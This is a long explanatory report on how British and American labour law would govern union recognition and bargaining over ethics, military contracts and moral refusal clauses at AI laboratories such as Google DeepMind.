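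Since 30 October the CAC has also disregarded anyone who joins the group after the day it receives the application. The GMB union's campaign at Amazon's warehouse in Coventry shows why unions wanted this change. GMB withdrew an application in 2023 after finding that the workforce was far larger than it had estimated, and accused Amazon of hiring more than 1,000 extra people to dilute its support. It applied again and lost the 2024 ballot by 28 votes. Google can now hire more researchers in London without changing the number of members the unions need.

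### Settling the bargaining unit

After accepting an application, the CAC gives the parties 20 working days to agree on the bargaining unit. If they don't agree, it has ten more to decide. It can extend both periods. In the Wikimedia Foundation case, which began under the earlier rules, the CWU applied on 6 August and the CAC confirmed on 20 August that the union had enough members, according to Wiki Workers United's timeline. But the hearing on the disputed roles was not due until 29 October.

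When a Central Arbitration Committee panel decides the bargaining unit, it gives the unit's compatibility with effective management priority over other considerations, such as the parties' views, the location of the staff and the aim of avoiding small, fragmented units. In the year to March 2026 the committee had to decide the unit in 13 cases and accepted the union's proposal in nine.

A change in the unit can defeat an application, because the CAC then repeats the membership test. Suppose a union has 150 members in a proposed unit of 1,200, and the CAC adds 800 support staff, none of whom are members. The union now needs 200 members, so its application fails. It could apply again for the larger unit once it had recruited more members, but would have to wait three years to apply for the original one. Organisers who expect a dispute over the unit would benefit from recruiting beyond the one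 they plan to propose.

### Recognition with or without a ballot

If more than half the unit belong to the union, the CAC must normally declare it recognised without a ballot. In a unit of 1,200, that means at least 601 members. The CAC must still hold a ballot if it thinks a vote would be good for industrial relations, if a significant number of union members credibly tell it that they do not want the union to bargain for them, or if the way people joined raises doubts about whether members want this.

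Google could try to use the last of these at DeepMind by arguing that many researchers joined to protest against military contracts and have little interest in bargaining over pay, hours and holidays. The 98% vote to seek recognition would be strong evidence against this, at least for members who had joined by then. But the organisers are preparing for a ballot, which suggests they do not expect to prove a majority.

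If a ballot is needed, an independent body conducts it at the workplace, by post or both, and the employer and the union share the cost. The body normally has 20 working days from its appointment to hold it. Staff will not be able to vote electronically on recognition until August 2027, according to Acas.

The union needs a majority of the votes cast. If 400 of the 1,200 people vote and the union wins by 210 to 190, the CAC must declare it recognised for all 1,200, though only 17.5% of them voted for it. Before 6 April 2026, the union also needed the support of at least 40% of the whole unit, or 480 people. Under that rule it would have fallen 270 votes short, and it could not have won even if all 400 voters had supported it.

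| People voting, out of 1,200 | Yes votes needed now | Yes votes needed before 6 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 201 | 480, so the union could not win |
| 600 | 301 | 480 |
| 960 | 481 | 481 |
| 1,200 | 601 | 601 |

The old 40% rule made no difference once turnout reached 80%, because any majority would then include 40% of the unit. Below that level, opponents could help to defeat the union by not voting, but now they have to vote against it. If turnout is just over half, as the DeepMind organisers hope, a little over 300 votes would be enough to win. A victory by 210 to 190 would give the union the same legal rights as a larger one, but Google's negotiators would know that fewer than one in five staff had voted for it.

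The CWU applied in May 2025 for recognition at Apple's shop in Cambridge, and the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) accepted the application in June. Under the test that then applied, this meant the CAC panel thought a majority would probably favour recognition. All 88 eligible workers voted in March 2026, and they rejected the union by 71 to 17. The CAC announced the result in May 2026, after dismissing the union's complaints about Apple's conduct. Researchers at DeepMind have different grievances from shop staff, but the case shows why signatures and early enthusiasm should not be counted as votes.

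It also shows how long the procedure can take. The vote came ten months after the application, partly because of a dispute over the union's access to staff. If every standard period in the DeepMind case ran in full, without extensions, the ballot would end around late February 2027. An early agreement on the bargaining unit would bring the ballot forward, and an argument over managers could delay it for months.

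Most unions that win recognition do so without a ballot. In the year to March 2026, voluntary agreements and recognitions without a ballot totalled 35, compared with 11 ballots and 76 new applications. These figures are only a rough guide to the success rate, because some cases began in one year and finished in another, and all of the results came before the CAC dropped its 40% rule.

### The three-year bar

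A union can withdraw its application without penalty until the CAC accepts it. Acceptance starts a three-year wait before the union can reapply for substantially the same unit, even if it withdraws before the vote. Losing a ballot starts a new three-year period. If the DeepMind staff voted no in early 2027, the CWU and Unite could not try again until early 2030. The ban applies only to the unions that lost, so Prospect could seek recognition for the same people.

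The April reforms have made the three-year bar riskier for inexperienced organisers. When a union had to show probable majority support, the CAC rejected many weak applications at the start, which did not trigger the bar. Now a union with 120 members in a unit of 1,200 can easily have its application accepted, lose the vote and be barred from reapplying for three years, a long time for researchers worried about what their laboratory will build in the near future. A careful union would wait until it had several hundred members or strong evidence of wider support.

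If the union wins, the parties have 30 working days to agree on how they will bargain. After that, either can ask the CAC to help and, if necessary, impose a method. A court can enforce an imposed method, and an employer that disobeyed the court's order would be in contempt. The CAC did not have to impose a method in 2025/26. For three years, the employer cannot use the statutory procedure to end recognition.

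The parties can also settle before the ballot. If Google and the unions signed a recognition agreement and jointly asked the CAC to stop the recognition process, Google could not end the agreement on its own for three years, but the unions could end it at any time.

### Unfair practices

Once the CAC accepts an application, neither side may try to influence the outcome through tactics such as dismissing, disciplining or otherwise penalising workers, buying votes, pressing people to reveal how they will vote, or using undue influence. For example, Google could not remove an organiser from a Gemini training team to weaken the campaign. Nor could it promise everyone in the unit a bonus if the union lost, because the rules also forbid offers that depend on the result.

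Employers may still argue against recognition. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that the company at first suggested that unions were undemocratic. Such an argument is unlikely to count as an unfair practice unless managers combine it with threats or pressure on individuals.

Either side can complain about an unfair practice until the fifth working day after voting ends. Before 30 October they had only one working day, and the CAC also had to decide whether the conduct had changed, or was likely to change, how someone voted. It now needs to find only that an unfair practice took place. This helps unions, because few workers will testify that a threat changed their vote. The CWU's complaint against Apple would still have failed, because the panel found that Apple had not used an unfair practice.

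If a complaint succeeds, the CAC can hold a new ballot, order the offender to put things right, or do both. It can declare the union recognised without a vote if the employer disobeys such an order or commits a second unfair practice. It can do this immediately if the employer has used violence or dismissed a union official. It can also refuse recognition to a union for similar misconduct.

### Getting into the building

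Since 30 October 2026 unions have also had a general right to ask for access to workplaces, both in person and digitally. The right applies to employers with at least 21 workers, and the union doesn't need to be recognised or have a minimum level of support, as the law firm CMS explains in *Trade union access rights*. A union can use this access to recruit and organise members, but not to organise strikes.

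According to Forsters' *The new trade union access right*, the employer has 15 working days to respond to an access request, and the two sides then have 25 working days to negotiate. If they cannot agree, or the employer ignores the request, the union can ask the CAC to decide. In deciding, the CAC must take account of a statutory code of practice, according to Global Workplace Insider's *Trade unions right of access to workplaces* (2026). The law firm Mills & Reeve notes that the code has guidance on high-security sites. A laboratory could reasonably keep organisers away from rooms where staff handle model weights, but would find it harder to justify refusing a meeting in the canteen or a message on the company's internal network.

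Prospect reached its agreement with Google three days after the right took effect. Kelly (2026) reported in *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* that the union can hold sessions about membership at Google's offices, including King's Cross, and contact staff online. Google said it had signed "to comply with the new UK workplace legislation" and wanted to preserve direct dialogue with employees. The agreement does not oblige Google to bargain with Prospect. The union hopes to recruit enough members to seek recognition, which Stan reported would give it a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI. Prospect had made a similar agreement with Meta in September, covering about 5,000 staff.

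If an employer breaks an access agreement it has signed, it first faces a declaration or an order from the CAC. It faces fines only for further breaches, up to £75,000 for the first of these, £150,000 for the second and £500,000 for each one after that. The breaches must fall within 12 months, according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins. Google could easily afford these sums, so bad publicity is probably the greater deterrent.

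The general right is too slow to help much in a recognition case that has already started, since the response and negotiation periods alone can take eight weeks. But unions in the recognition procedure have a separate right of access. They must ask for it within five working days of the CAC accepting the application, and the CAC cannot extend this deadline. The parties then have 20 working days to agree on terms before the CAC decides. The same five-day limit applies if the union wants an independent person to send its material to everyone's home address. The union pays for this service and never sees the addresses. If the CWU missed the deadline at DeepMind, it could still post material during the ballot, but it could not use the recognition procedure to request meetings later.

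### Winning an election in the United States

American employers can also recognise a union voluntarily, usually after seeing signed cards from a majority of the staff. Microsoft, for example, promised in 2022 to stay neutral when workers at its video-game studios organised, and several groups there have since won recognition.

If the employer refuses, the union can petition the NLRB for an election with signatures from at least 30% of the proposed unit. In a unit of 1,200, that is 360 signatures, three times the number of members a British union needs, although signing a card is a smaller commitment than joining a union. American unions usually wait until well over half the unit has signed, because support tends to fall once the employer starts to campaign.

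The bargaining unit that the NLRB approves has to be appropriate, but it need not be the best one possible. A team of 60 that tests models for dangerous behaviour could ask for its own election with 18 signatures, and might get it if its work and management were distinct enough from the rest of the laboratory. This would be harder in Britain, where the CAC tries to avoid small, fragmented units. Even if the team succeeded, a union that represented only safety staff would have little influence over the people building the models.

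In the United States, a majority of the votes cast wins, so a result of 210 to 190 would also be enough. A union that loses can seek another election in the same unit after 12 months, compared with three years in Britain. Unions also receive the voters' home addresses and any personal phone numbers and email addresses that the employer holds. But the Supreme Court held in *Lechmere* (1992) that employers can keep outside organisers off their property in nearly all cases, so researchers have to do most of the campaigning themselves.

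Under section 9(b)(1) of the NLRA, the Board cannot put professional employees in a unit with nonprofessional staff unless a majority of the professionals who vote agree to it. The Act defines professional work partly by its need for advanced knowledge that people normally acquire through long, specialised study. A research scientist whose job normally requires a doctorate would almost certainly qualify. A software engineer's status is less clear, particularly at a company that hires self-taught programmers for the same role.

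Suppose an American laboratory has 700 professionals and 500 other staff in the proposed unit. The professionals' ballot paper asks whether they want to share a unit with the others and whether they want the union. If they vote 210 to 190 against sharing, the Board counts the two groups' votes on the union separately. The union might then win among the other staff but lose among the professionals, whose skills would give it the most leverage. An employer could also slow the process by disputing which jobs are professional. British law has no equivalent rule for professionals.

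The American system can be fast when the employer and the union agree on the bargaining unit. Wikimedia's American staff started after their British colleagues but had voted by early September, while the British staff were still arguing about managers in October.

### Refusing to bargain

An American employer that loses can start a second, slower contest by refusing to bargain so that a court will review the union's certification, as Google did in the Accenture Flex case. The union files a charge, the Board finds the refusal unlawful and orders the company to negotiate, and the company challenges that order in a federal appeals court. Only a court can enforce the order, and the Board cannot fine the company for the delay.

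A group of YouTube Music contractors in Texas, employed by the outsourcing company Cognizant, voted 41 to 0 for the Alphabet Workers Union in April 2023. Google denied that it was their joint employer and refused to bargain, and the Board ruled against it in January 2024. Google's contract with Cognizant ended before the appeals court reached a decision. The court dismissed the case as moot in early 2025, and Google never negotiated with the contractors.

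Google would have a weaker case for refusing to bargain with its own researchers, because it could not deny employing them. It could still argue that the unit wrongly included supervisors or managerial employees, or that the union had broken the election rules. A shortage of Board members can add to the delay. President Trump dismissed one member in January 2025, and for most of that year the Board had too few to decide cases.

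### The Cemex doctrine

In *Cemex* (2023), a case about a building-materials company's drivers, the NLRB tried to make it riskier for employers to break the law during a union campaign. When a union with majority support demands recognition, the employer must either recognise it or promptly ask for an election, unless the union has already petitioned for one. If the employer then commits violations serious enough to invalidate the election, the NLRB can order it to bargain without another vote.

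This would make signed cards much more valuable to researchers. Suppose 700 people in a unit of 1,200 signed, and the laboratory dismissed two organisers and won the election. Under *Cemex*, the union could get a bargaining order. Previously, it would normally have got a second election, months later and without the two organisers.

In March 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit rejected the *Cemex* doctrine in a case brought by Brown-Forman, which owns a bourbon distillery in Kentucky. The Teamsters union had lost an election there after the company announced a pay rise and other benefits, and the Board had ordered the company to bargain. The court held that the Board had exceeded its power to decide individual cases by using *Cemex* to create a general policy.

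The ruling binds courts only in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, and the Californian laboratories fall under the Ninth Circuit. But a company can challenge a Board order in any circuit where it does business. Google has data centres in Ohio and Tennessee, so it could try to take a *Cemex* order to the court that has already rejected the doctrine. The Board can also abandon *Cemex*, as it often does with contested precedents when its membership changes. Researchers would be unwise to build a campaign around *Cemex*.

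The Supreme Court's older and narrower rule from *Gissel* (1969) still applies. It allows the Board to order bargaining when an employer's violations are so serious that a fair election has become unlikely. Dismissing most of an organising committee might meet that test, but one unlawful threat from a manager probably would not.

### Unions at American AI laboratories

No union appears to have won recognition for researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google's American AI teams, and there are no reports of a petition to the NLRB for any of them. Technology workers rarely unionise. Steinhorn cites official figures that 3.7% of Americans in computer and mathematical jobs are in unions, compared with about 10% of workers in other jobs, and attributes the low rate partly to high pay and stock options.

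Google has the most organised workforce of the three. In July 2026 union leaders delivered a petition with 4,500 signatures to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). The petition was an appeal to management and could not start an NLRB election, which requires signatures showing that employees want a union to represent them. It suggests that job security can attract far more public support at Google than opposition to military contracts, since the letter against the Pentagon deal had about a thousand signatures.

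A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that some Anthropic staff are interested in organising, partly because they worry about concentrated power in the company's governance. The employee also described Anthropic staff as more devoted to their founder, Dario Amodei, and to the company's mission than staff at other AI companies. This evidence is second-hand and comes from someone at a competitor. But an organiser at Anthropic would need support from only 30% of a suitable unit to obtain an election, and could begin with a single team.

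## Must a laboratory negotiate over ethics oversight and the right to refuse projects?

A laboratory in Britain has no duty to negotiate over ethics oversight or the right to refuse projects, unless it agrees to. An American laboratory with a certified union would probably have to negotiate over a right to refuse projects, but not over which customers it serves.

According to Steinhorn, Google holds that staff may negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays. The union's supporters want negotiations to cover much more, including ethics. In ZNetwork's *AI workers against the war machine*, a DeepMind employee wrote that the CWU would also seek assurances about redundancies caused by automation.

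### Bargaining under compulsory recognition

Google is right about the recognition that the CAC can impose. Schedule A1 to TULRCA defines bargaining as negotiations "relating to pay, hours and holidays", unless the two sides agree on other matters. The CAC cannot add to the list. In a 2014 case, the panel reminded both parties that it "must confine itself" to those three subjects (Central Arbitration Committee, *Method Decision*).

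The government chose this narrow scope deliberately. Its 1999 bill used TULRCA's much broader general definition of collective bargaining until ministers amended it in committee. The minister responsible, Michael Wills, called the three subjects "a minimalist selection" that both sides would find restrictive, giving them a reason to agree on something broader.

A case involving the CWU casts doubt on that prediction. In June 2023 the union applied for recognition for software engineers, test engineers and others at Saab UK, a defence company. It won a ballot, but the two sides could not agree on how to bargain. The Central Arbitration Committee's *Method Decision* (2024) records that Saab asked the panel not to depart from the standard method. The union complained that Saab had tried to insert a clause against industrial action, and said its members felt driven to accept the standard method.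 The panel imposed it in December 2024, 18 months after the application. An employer that wants to discuss as little as possible can wait for the panel to impose the standard method.

Under the standard method, three representatives from each side meet to negotiate once a year:

1. The union sends the employer a written claim, with its reasons and main evidence.
2. The two sides meet within ten working days to discuss it.
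3. The employer has another 15 working days to accept the claim or answer it in writing, with the estimated cost of each element.
4. If they still disagree after up to two more rounds of meetings, they consider asking Acas to conciliate.

If Google followed every step and then rejected the whole claim, it would have done all that the law requires.

An imposed method also obliges the employer to consult the union periodically about training. The union could ask what training Google plans for people who adapt models to military use, and propose that the training cover the risks, but it could not use these meetings to object to the contract itself.

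### How far "pay, hours and holidays" stretches

The leading case is the Court of Appeal's *British Airline Pilots Association v Jet2.Com Ltd* (2017). The CAC had made the airline Jet2 recognise the pilots' union in 2010. In 2014 the union proposed a detailed agreement on rostering, which included a committee of managers and union representatives to monitor how the airline drew up rosters. Jet2 refused to negotiate over most of it, arguing that the law covered only "core" terms that would give individual pilots contractual rights. The High Court agreed.

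The Court of Appeal rejected that restriction. It held that a proposal qualifies if it relates to pay, hours or holidays in the ordinary sense, even if it concerns a procedure and gives nobody an enforceable right. The monitoring committee therefore qualified, because rosters determine when pilots work. The court accepted that the link could sometimes be too remote. The union conceded, for example, that a rest lounge for pilots on standby did not relate to their hours. Jet2 also complained that the committee would make the airline less flexible, but the court pointed out that Jet2 could negotiate over the committee without having to accept it.

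Under *Jet2*, the DeepMind unions could bring parts of their programme into negotiations. They could ask for a rule that declining a military project must not reduce anyone's bonus, since the court gave performance pay as an example of a subject that may depend on managers' evaluations. By analogy with the rostering committee, they could also propose a joint committee to check that managers followed the rule. They could ask that only volunteers be on call overnight for a classified system, because that concerns hours. Google could refuse to discuss the right to decline the project in the first place, because that concerns duties. An ethics body that reviews contracts is even less connected to pay, so Google could almost certainly refuse to discuss that too.

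In *Jet2*, the airline argued that a share incentive scheme was not "pay", but the appeal judges did not need to decide the point. It matters to AI researchers because they often receive much of their compensation in shares. If Google took the same position, the unions might have to go to court before they could bargain over share grants. The *Jet2* litigation over rosters took more than two years.

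### What Google could agree to

Google can also negotiate about anything it likes. *Statutory Recognition* describes two ways to do this, through a wholly voluntary agreement or through a "semi-voluntary" one reached after a union formally requests it. In either case, the usual starting point is section 178 of TULRCA, reproduced in *Part IV Industrial Relations*, which defines collective bargaining for most other purposes. The subjects it lists include terms and conditions, discipline, the suspension of duties, the "allocation of work or the duties of employment between workers", and machinery for consultation about any of these.

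A moral refusal clause fits this list easily. Letting a researcher decline to adapt Gemini for choosing targets, and having a colleague take over, concerns the allocation of work. A promise not to punish the researcher who declined concerns discipline. Ending the lifelong ban on disparaging DeepMind would also fit, as a change to terms and conditions, although staff cannot make Google discuss it under imposed recognition.

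An ethics oversight body would be machinery for a listed subject if it heard disputes between managers and researchers who had refused work, but not if it decided whether Google should sell to the Israeli government. A promise to end military contracts would not be a listed subject either. Google could still agree to such a body or promise, but those terms would fall outside the statutory definition of a collective agreement. A recognised union can demand information it needs for bargaining, but only about subjects within that definition for which the employer recognises it. Even then, the employer can withhold anything that it received in confidence or whose disclosure would harm national security. Section 178 would therefore give the CWU no right to see the terms of the Pentagon deal.

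Any deal would also need careful drafting, because British law presumes that a collective agreement is not a legally binding contract between the union and the employer. Its terms usually become enforceable by becoming part of each worker's own contract, but courts do not accept that every term does. In *Malone* (2010), which the *Jet2* judgment discusses, British Airways had agreed minimum cabin crew numbers with its unions. The Court of Appeal held that individual crew members could not enforce the numbers, because a few people could then have grounded a flight by refusing to work short-staffed, with consequences the judges thought British Airways could never have intended.

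Google could make the same argument about a vaguely worded moral refusal clause that let five engineers stop a product launch. The researchers would be best protected by an express statement that each of them can enforce the clause, and a procedure for moving the work to someone else. This would weaken the clause's power to stop a project but make the individual right much safer.

A union that has a voluntary agreement with an employer can still apply to the CAC for compulsory recognition if the agreement leaves out pay, hours or holidays. The CWU and Unite could therefore sign a deal with Google on the right to refuse projects and apply for recognition over pay later. But a deal between Google and Prospect for the same staff would block their application, even if it covered only the right to refuse.

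### Mandatory and permissive subjects in the United States

The NLRA requires an employer and a certified union to bargain in good faith over wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment", which are called mandatory subjects. An employer usually may not change its practice on a mandatory subject until it has bargained with the union to an impasse, the point at which further talks would be useless. It may then put its final offer into effect. Either side may raise a permissive subject, but the other may refuse to discuss it.

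The Supreme Court drew this line in *Borg-Warner* (1958). The company refused to sign any contract that did not require employees to vote on management's last offer before striking. The Court held that the vote was a matter between the employees and their union, so the company could propose the clause but not insist on it. The introduction to Open Casebook's *Subjects of Bargaining* explains that the company's good faith on other matters was no defence.

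The rule also applies to unions. If a union at an American laboratory agreed on pay but refused to sign until the company created an ethics body, the company could file a charge against it. British law has no equivalent rule, so the CWU could decline to settle a pay claim while it pressed Google to discuss ethics. This does not mean its members could lawfully strike over the issue.

Two later cases set limits on management's freedom to act without bargaining. In *Fibreboard* (1964), a manufacturer dismissed its maintenance staff and hired a contractor to do the same work in the same plant for less money. The Supreme Court held that it should have bargained over the decision. Justice Stewart agreed with the result but wrote in a concurrence that employers need not bargain over decisions "at the core of entrepreneurial control", such as what to invest in. An opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Newspaper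 Guild of Greater Philadelphia, Local 10 v. National Labor Relations Board* relies on this passage. Stewart's concurrence has since become more influential than the majority opinion.

In *First National Maintenance* (1981), a cleaning company ended its contract with a nursing home after a dispute over its fee and dismissed the 35 people who worked there. The Court held that the company had to bargain over the effects, such as severance pay, but not over ending the contract. Bargaining over decisions of this kind is compulsory only if its benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business.

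The DeepMind demands would divide in this way if staff at an American laboratory made them:

- **Ending military contracts** is a permissive subject. *First National* was itself about whether to keep a customer, and it went against the union even though the decision cost its members their jobs.
- **Restoring the commitment on weapons and surveillance** is also permissive if the commitment only limits what the company sells. A union would have a better argument if the commitment had also protected employees who refused to do prohibited work, because removing it would then expose them to discipline.
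- **An ethics oversight body** is permissive if it reviews products and customers. Its role in settling employees' grievances would be mandatory, as grievance procedures are.
- **A moral refusal clause** is probably mandatory, since it determines what work an employee must do and when the company may discipline her. The company would reply that the clause lets employees obstruct its choice of products. That reply would be much weaker if managers could give the work to someone else.

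Neither the courts nor the NLRB appear to have ruled on a moral refusal clause at a technology company, so the last of these is a prediction based on cases about ordinary work rules.

Bargaining over effects could give an American union more influence than the list suggests. If a laboratory took on classified work, it might require security clearances, move people into rooms where they could not carry phones, or stop them from publishing. The union could demand to bargain over each change. An NLRB decision (2022) on the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* shows the limits of this approach. The newspaper had cut two print days a week as it moved to digital publication and laid off two employees. The NLRB's general counsel did not argue that the newspaper had to bargain over going digital, but the judge who first heard the case found that it had to bargain over the layoffs as an effect of that decision.

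Automation is the area where a union might gain a say in the decision itself. If a laboratory replaced its human safety testers with AI agents to save money and otherwise kept the testing the same, the union could cite *Fibreboard*. If the agents made possible a kind of testing that people could not do, the company could argue that it was changing the direction of its business and cite *First National*. A union that wanted to keep people involved in testing for safety reasons might therefore be most effective if it argued about staffing costs.

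### Newspaper ethics codes

The closest American precedent on ethics concerns the *Pottstown Mercury*, a Pennsylvania newspaper. In the 1970s its owner adopted a code of ethics and office rules without bargaining with the Newspaper Guild, and gave two employees warning letters. The NLRB first decided, in 1977, that the paper had to bargain over the code's penalties but not its content. In 1980 the D.C. Circuit rejected that division, reasoning that a rule and its penalty belong together, and sent the case back to the NLRB.

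In *Peerless Publications, Inc. (Pottstown Mercury)* (1987), the NLRB adopted a new test, which presumes that a code is a mandatory subject of bargaining if employees can be punished under it. A newspaper can avoid bargaining only if the code is narrow and clear, protects the "core purposes of the enterprise", such as editorial integrity, and applies only to the staff it needs to cover.

The *Mercury*'s code failed because it covered maintenance and circulation workers as well as reporters, restricted employees' political activity, and regulated their private lives. It also required anyone who did not fully subscribe to it to come forward and explain why, which the Board considered a way of bypassing the union. The Board ordered the newspaper to rescind the code and withdraw the warnings. A laboratory that made researchers either sign a pledge to support its work with the military or explain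 their refusal to a manager would invite the same objection.

Other kinds of employer can rarely use the newspaper exception. In the NLRB's *Virginia Mason Hospital* (2011), a Seattle hospital required nurses who had refused a flu vaccine to wear masks or take antiviral drugs. It argued that protecting patients was its core purpose, and a judge accepted this. The Board reversed the judge and confined the *Peerless* exception to newspapers. It reasoned that otherwise almost every employer could describe its rules as essential to its purpose and avoid bargaining. An AI company that imposed a safety code on its staff would be in the hospital's position. It could still argue that *First National* excused it from bargaining, a defence the Board left for the judge to consider.

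These cases help a union bargain over ethical rules that a company imposes on its employees, but the DeepMind staff mostly want rules that bind the company. *Peerless* therefore supports the moral refusal clause, which concerns when an employer may discipline someone, much better than it supports a ban on weapons contracts.

### Clauses that bar certain customers

An American laboratory's promise to its union not to sell to the military could be void, even if the laboratory made it willingly. Section 8(e) of the NLRA, added in 1959, prohibits an employer and a union from agreeing that the employer will stop handling another employer's products or "cease doing business with any other person". The NLRB's *"Hot Cargo" agreements (Section 8(e))* lists exceptions for construction and clothing manufacture, but none for technology.

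The old clauses that Congress had in mind looked rather like a moral refusal clause. According to CalChamber, the California Chamber of Commerce, they typically let employees refuse to handle goods going to or from an employer that the union had designated as "unfair". Truck drivers could refuse these goods, known as hot cargo, and so put pressure on a company that did not employ them.

The Supreme Court limited the ban in *National Woodwork* (1967, available on Justia). Carpenters on a housing project had a contract that let them refuse to hang prefabricated doors. The Court upheld the clause because its purpose was to preserve work that the carpenters traditionally did themselves. Under a later appeals court decision, also on Justia, the test is whether the agreement addresses the employer's relations with its own staff or serves the union's objectives elsewhere. A clause against selling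 Gemini to the Pentagon would fall in the second category unless the union could show that it mainly protected the staff's own working conditions.

The ban in section 8(e) probably protects the Pentagon as a customer, even though the *National Labor Relations Act* excludes governments from its definition of "employer". Section 8(e) also protects any other "person", and the Act's definition of that word does not exclude governments. In *Plumbers' Union v. Door County* (1959), a Wisconsin county had hired a non-union plumbing contractor, and a union picketed the site. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the county counted as a person under the neighbouring ban on secondary boycotts, in which a union puts pressure on one business to make it stop dealing with another. It is less certain that this reasoning covers a foreign government such as Israel's, but contractors that buy on its behalf would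 count as persons.

A political or moral motive does not make a secondary boycott lawful. In *Allied International* (1982), American dockworkers refused to handle Soviet cargo in protest at the invasion of Afghanistan. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was an unlawful secondary boycott, although the union wanted nothing from the Soviet Union as an employer. Demanding that a company impose stricter terms on a customer, rather than drop it, may also be unlawful. In a 1971 case about a construction site, the Court ruled against a union that had pressed a contractor to make its subcontractors change their practices or lose their contracts. If a union contract required a laboratory to insist on human approval of every military strike, the company's lawyers could cite that case.

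An American union could reduce the risk in several ways. A moral refusal clause could describe kinds of work, such as software that selects human targets, without naming any customer. It could let each employee decide whether to do such work and leave the company free to use other staff. Its purpose would then be to protect employees from work they consider wrong, which concerns the company's relations with its own staff. But if the union's leaders announced that the clause would force the company to drop the Pentagon as a customer, the NLRB could treat the announcement as evidence of the clause's real purpose.

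The ban in Section 8(e) applies only to agreements with unions. Google could lawfully publish a promise not to make weapons, as it did in 2018, or make a similar promise to its shareholders, but the same promise in a union contract might be unenforceable. British law has no equivalent ban, so an agreement between DeepMind and the CWU could exclude military customers if Google accepted it.

### Ethics committees that the company creates

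An American laboratory without a union might break the law by offering its staff an ethics committee instead. Section 8(a)(2) of the NLRA forbids an employer to dominate a labour organisation, interfere with how it is run, or support it financially. Congress wanted to stop companies from setting up unions they controlled to keep out independent ones, and it defined labour organisations broadly. A committee qualifies if employees take part in it and it exists at least partly for "dealing with" the employer over grievances, pay, hours or conditions of work, even if it has no formal members, officers or fees.

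*Electromation* (1992) concerned a manufacturer of electrical parts that set up five committees of employees and managers after complaints about changes to its pay and attendance policies. The company chose the subjects, which included absenteeism, pay progression and a smoking ban, and paid employees for attending. The NLRB held that the committees were labour organisations that the company unlawfully dominated, and a federal appeals court agreed. Congress later passed a bill to allow more such committees, but President Clinton vetoed it in 1996.

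The NLRB reached the opposite result in *Crown Cork & Seal* (2001). Employees at a can factory in Texas served on seven committees that ran much of the plant. The committees could stop production, investigate accidents and decide on discipline short of suspension, and the plant manager nearly always accepted the decisions that reached him. The Board held that the committees were not "dealing with" management, because they exercised management's own authority instead of making proposals for the company to accept or reject, as the committees at Electromation had.

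Whether a laboratory's committee is lawful depends on both its subject and its powers. Suppose Anthropic or OpenAI invited ten elected researchers to discuss with executives whether a model was safe to release. If they discussed only the risk to the public, the committee would probably be lawful, since public risk is not a condition of work. If they also proposed how the company should treat researchers who refuse projects, and executives replied to the proposals, the committee would look much more like those in *Electromation*, and the NLRB could order the company to disband it.

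The company could avoid this by giving the committee real power to decide, as at the can factory, though its members might then count as managerial employees. It could also appoint only outsiders, as Google did in 2019 with an AI advisory council, which it abandoned little more than a week after announcing it, following a staff protest against one of the members. A body that a union had negotiated at arm's length would avoid employer domination and be harder to abolish while the contract lasted.

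### Information and consultation in Britain

British law encourages the kind of staff body that American law restricts. Under the Information and Consultation of Employees Regulations 2004, employees of a British organisation with at least 50 staff can request a formal arrangement for management to inform and consult them, even if they have no union. The threshold for a request is 2% of employees, with a minimum of 15 people and a maximum of 2,500. Until April 2020 it was 10%.

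If the 1,200 people in the proposed DeepMind unit were a company's entire staff, 24 of them could make the request. Across Google UK's roughly 7,000 employees, it would take 140. Employees can send their names to the CAC, which tells the employer how many people have asked without identifying them. Requests made within six months of each other count together.

The employer must then arrange for staff to choose negotiators, and the two sides can agree on whatever subjects they like, including the ethics of new contracts. An employer that already has a suitable agreement can instead put a request from fewer than 40% of its staff to a ballot. If the employer refuses to negotiate, or the talks fail, default rules apply. Staff elect one representative for every 50 employees, up to 25, and the employer must do three things:

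- inform them about the recent and probable development of its activities and economic situation;
- inform and consult them about the likely development of employment, especially any threat to jobs;
- consult them, with a view to reaching agreement, on decisions likely to lead to substantial changes in how it organises work or in employees' contracts.

The first duty could require Google to tell representatives about a major move into military work, but not to consult them. The third could apply if Google decided to create a separate classified division and transfer 200 researchers to it. Google would have to discuss the plan with representatives before carrying it out, but could go ahead without their agreement. Managers may withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the business, though the representatives can challenge this before the CAC.

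Enforcement is modest. The CAC can order an employer to comply, but it cannot suspend or reverse anything the employer has done, so a signed contract would stand. The Employment Appeal Tribunal can impose a penalty of up to £75,000. In 2007 it fined the publisher Macmillan £55,000 because the company had repeatedly ignored its duties.

These rules would not give DeepMind's staff an ethics oversight body with any authority. But they might be useful if the unions lost the recognition ballot, because the three-year bar on new recognition applications does not apply to requests made under them. Two dozen researchers could then obtain a forum where managers had to describe the company's direction to elected colleagues. However, Google might offer such a forum during the campaign as a reason to vote against the unions.

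### Agreements that already exist

Journalists and screenwriters have gone further than AI researchers in negotiating over ethics and AI. In the United States, many Newspaper Guild contracts allow reporters to keep their names off a story to which they object. This right of refusal is limited, since the newspaper can still publish the story. In Britain, the Leveson inquiry into the press recommended in 2012 that the industry consider a contractual clause to protect journalists who refuse to break its code of practice. A moral refusal clause at a laboratory could likewise refer to a written code, which would leave less room for dispute than relying on each researcher's conscience.

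Politico's American union contract requires the company to give notice before introducing technology that substantially affects jobs, and to use AI in newsgathering only with human oversight and in line with its standards of journalistic ethics. In late 2025 an arbitrator found that Politico had broken these terms with two AI tools, one of which published automatic summaries of live political events. This is strong evidence that a union can turn an employer's ethical standards into obligations that an arbitrator will enforce, at least where those standards govern the employees' own work.

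The Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement with the Hollywood studios, reached after a 148-day strike, bars studios from requiring writers to use AI and provides for regular meetings about how the studios use it. In December 2023, Microsoft agreed that its video-game subsidiary ZeniMax would follow Microsoft's published AI principles, notify its workers' union when AI might affect their work, and bargain over the effects if the union asked.

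None of these agreements lets employees choose the company's customers, and no published agreement at a technology company appears to do so. Workers at Lucas Aerospace, a British manufacturer that depended heavily on military orders, came closest to trying. Their shop stewards, faced with job losses, drew up a plan in 1976 for about 150 alternative products, including medical equipment and heat pumps. Management refused to negotiate over it.

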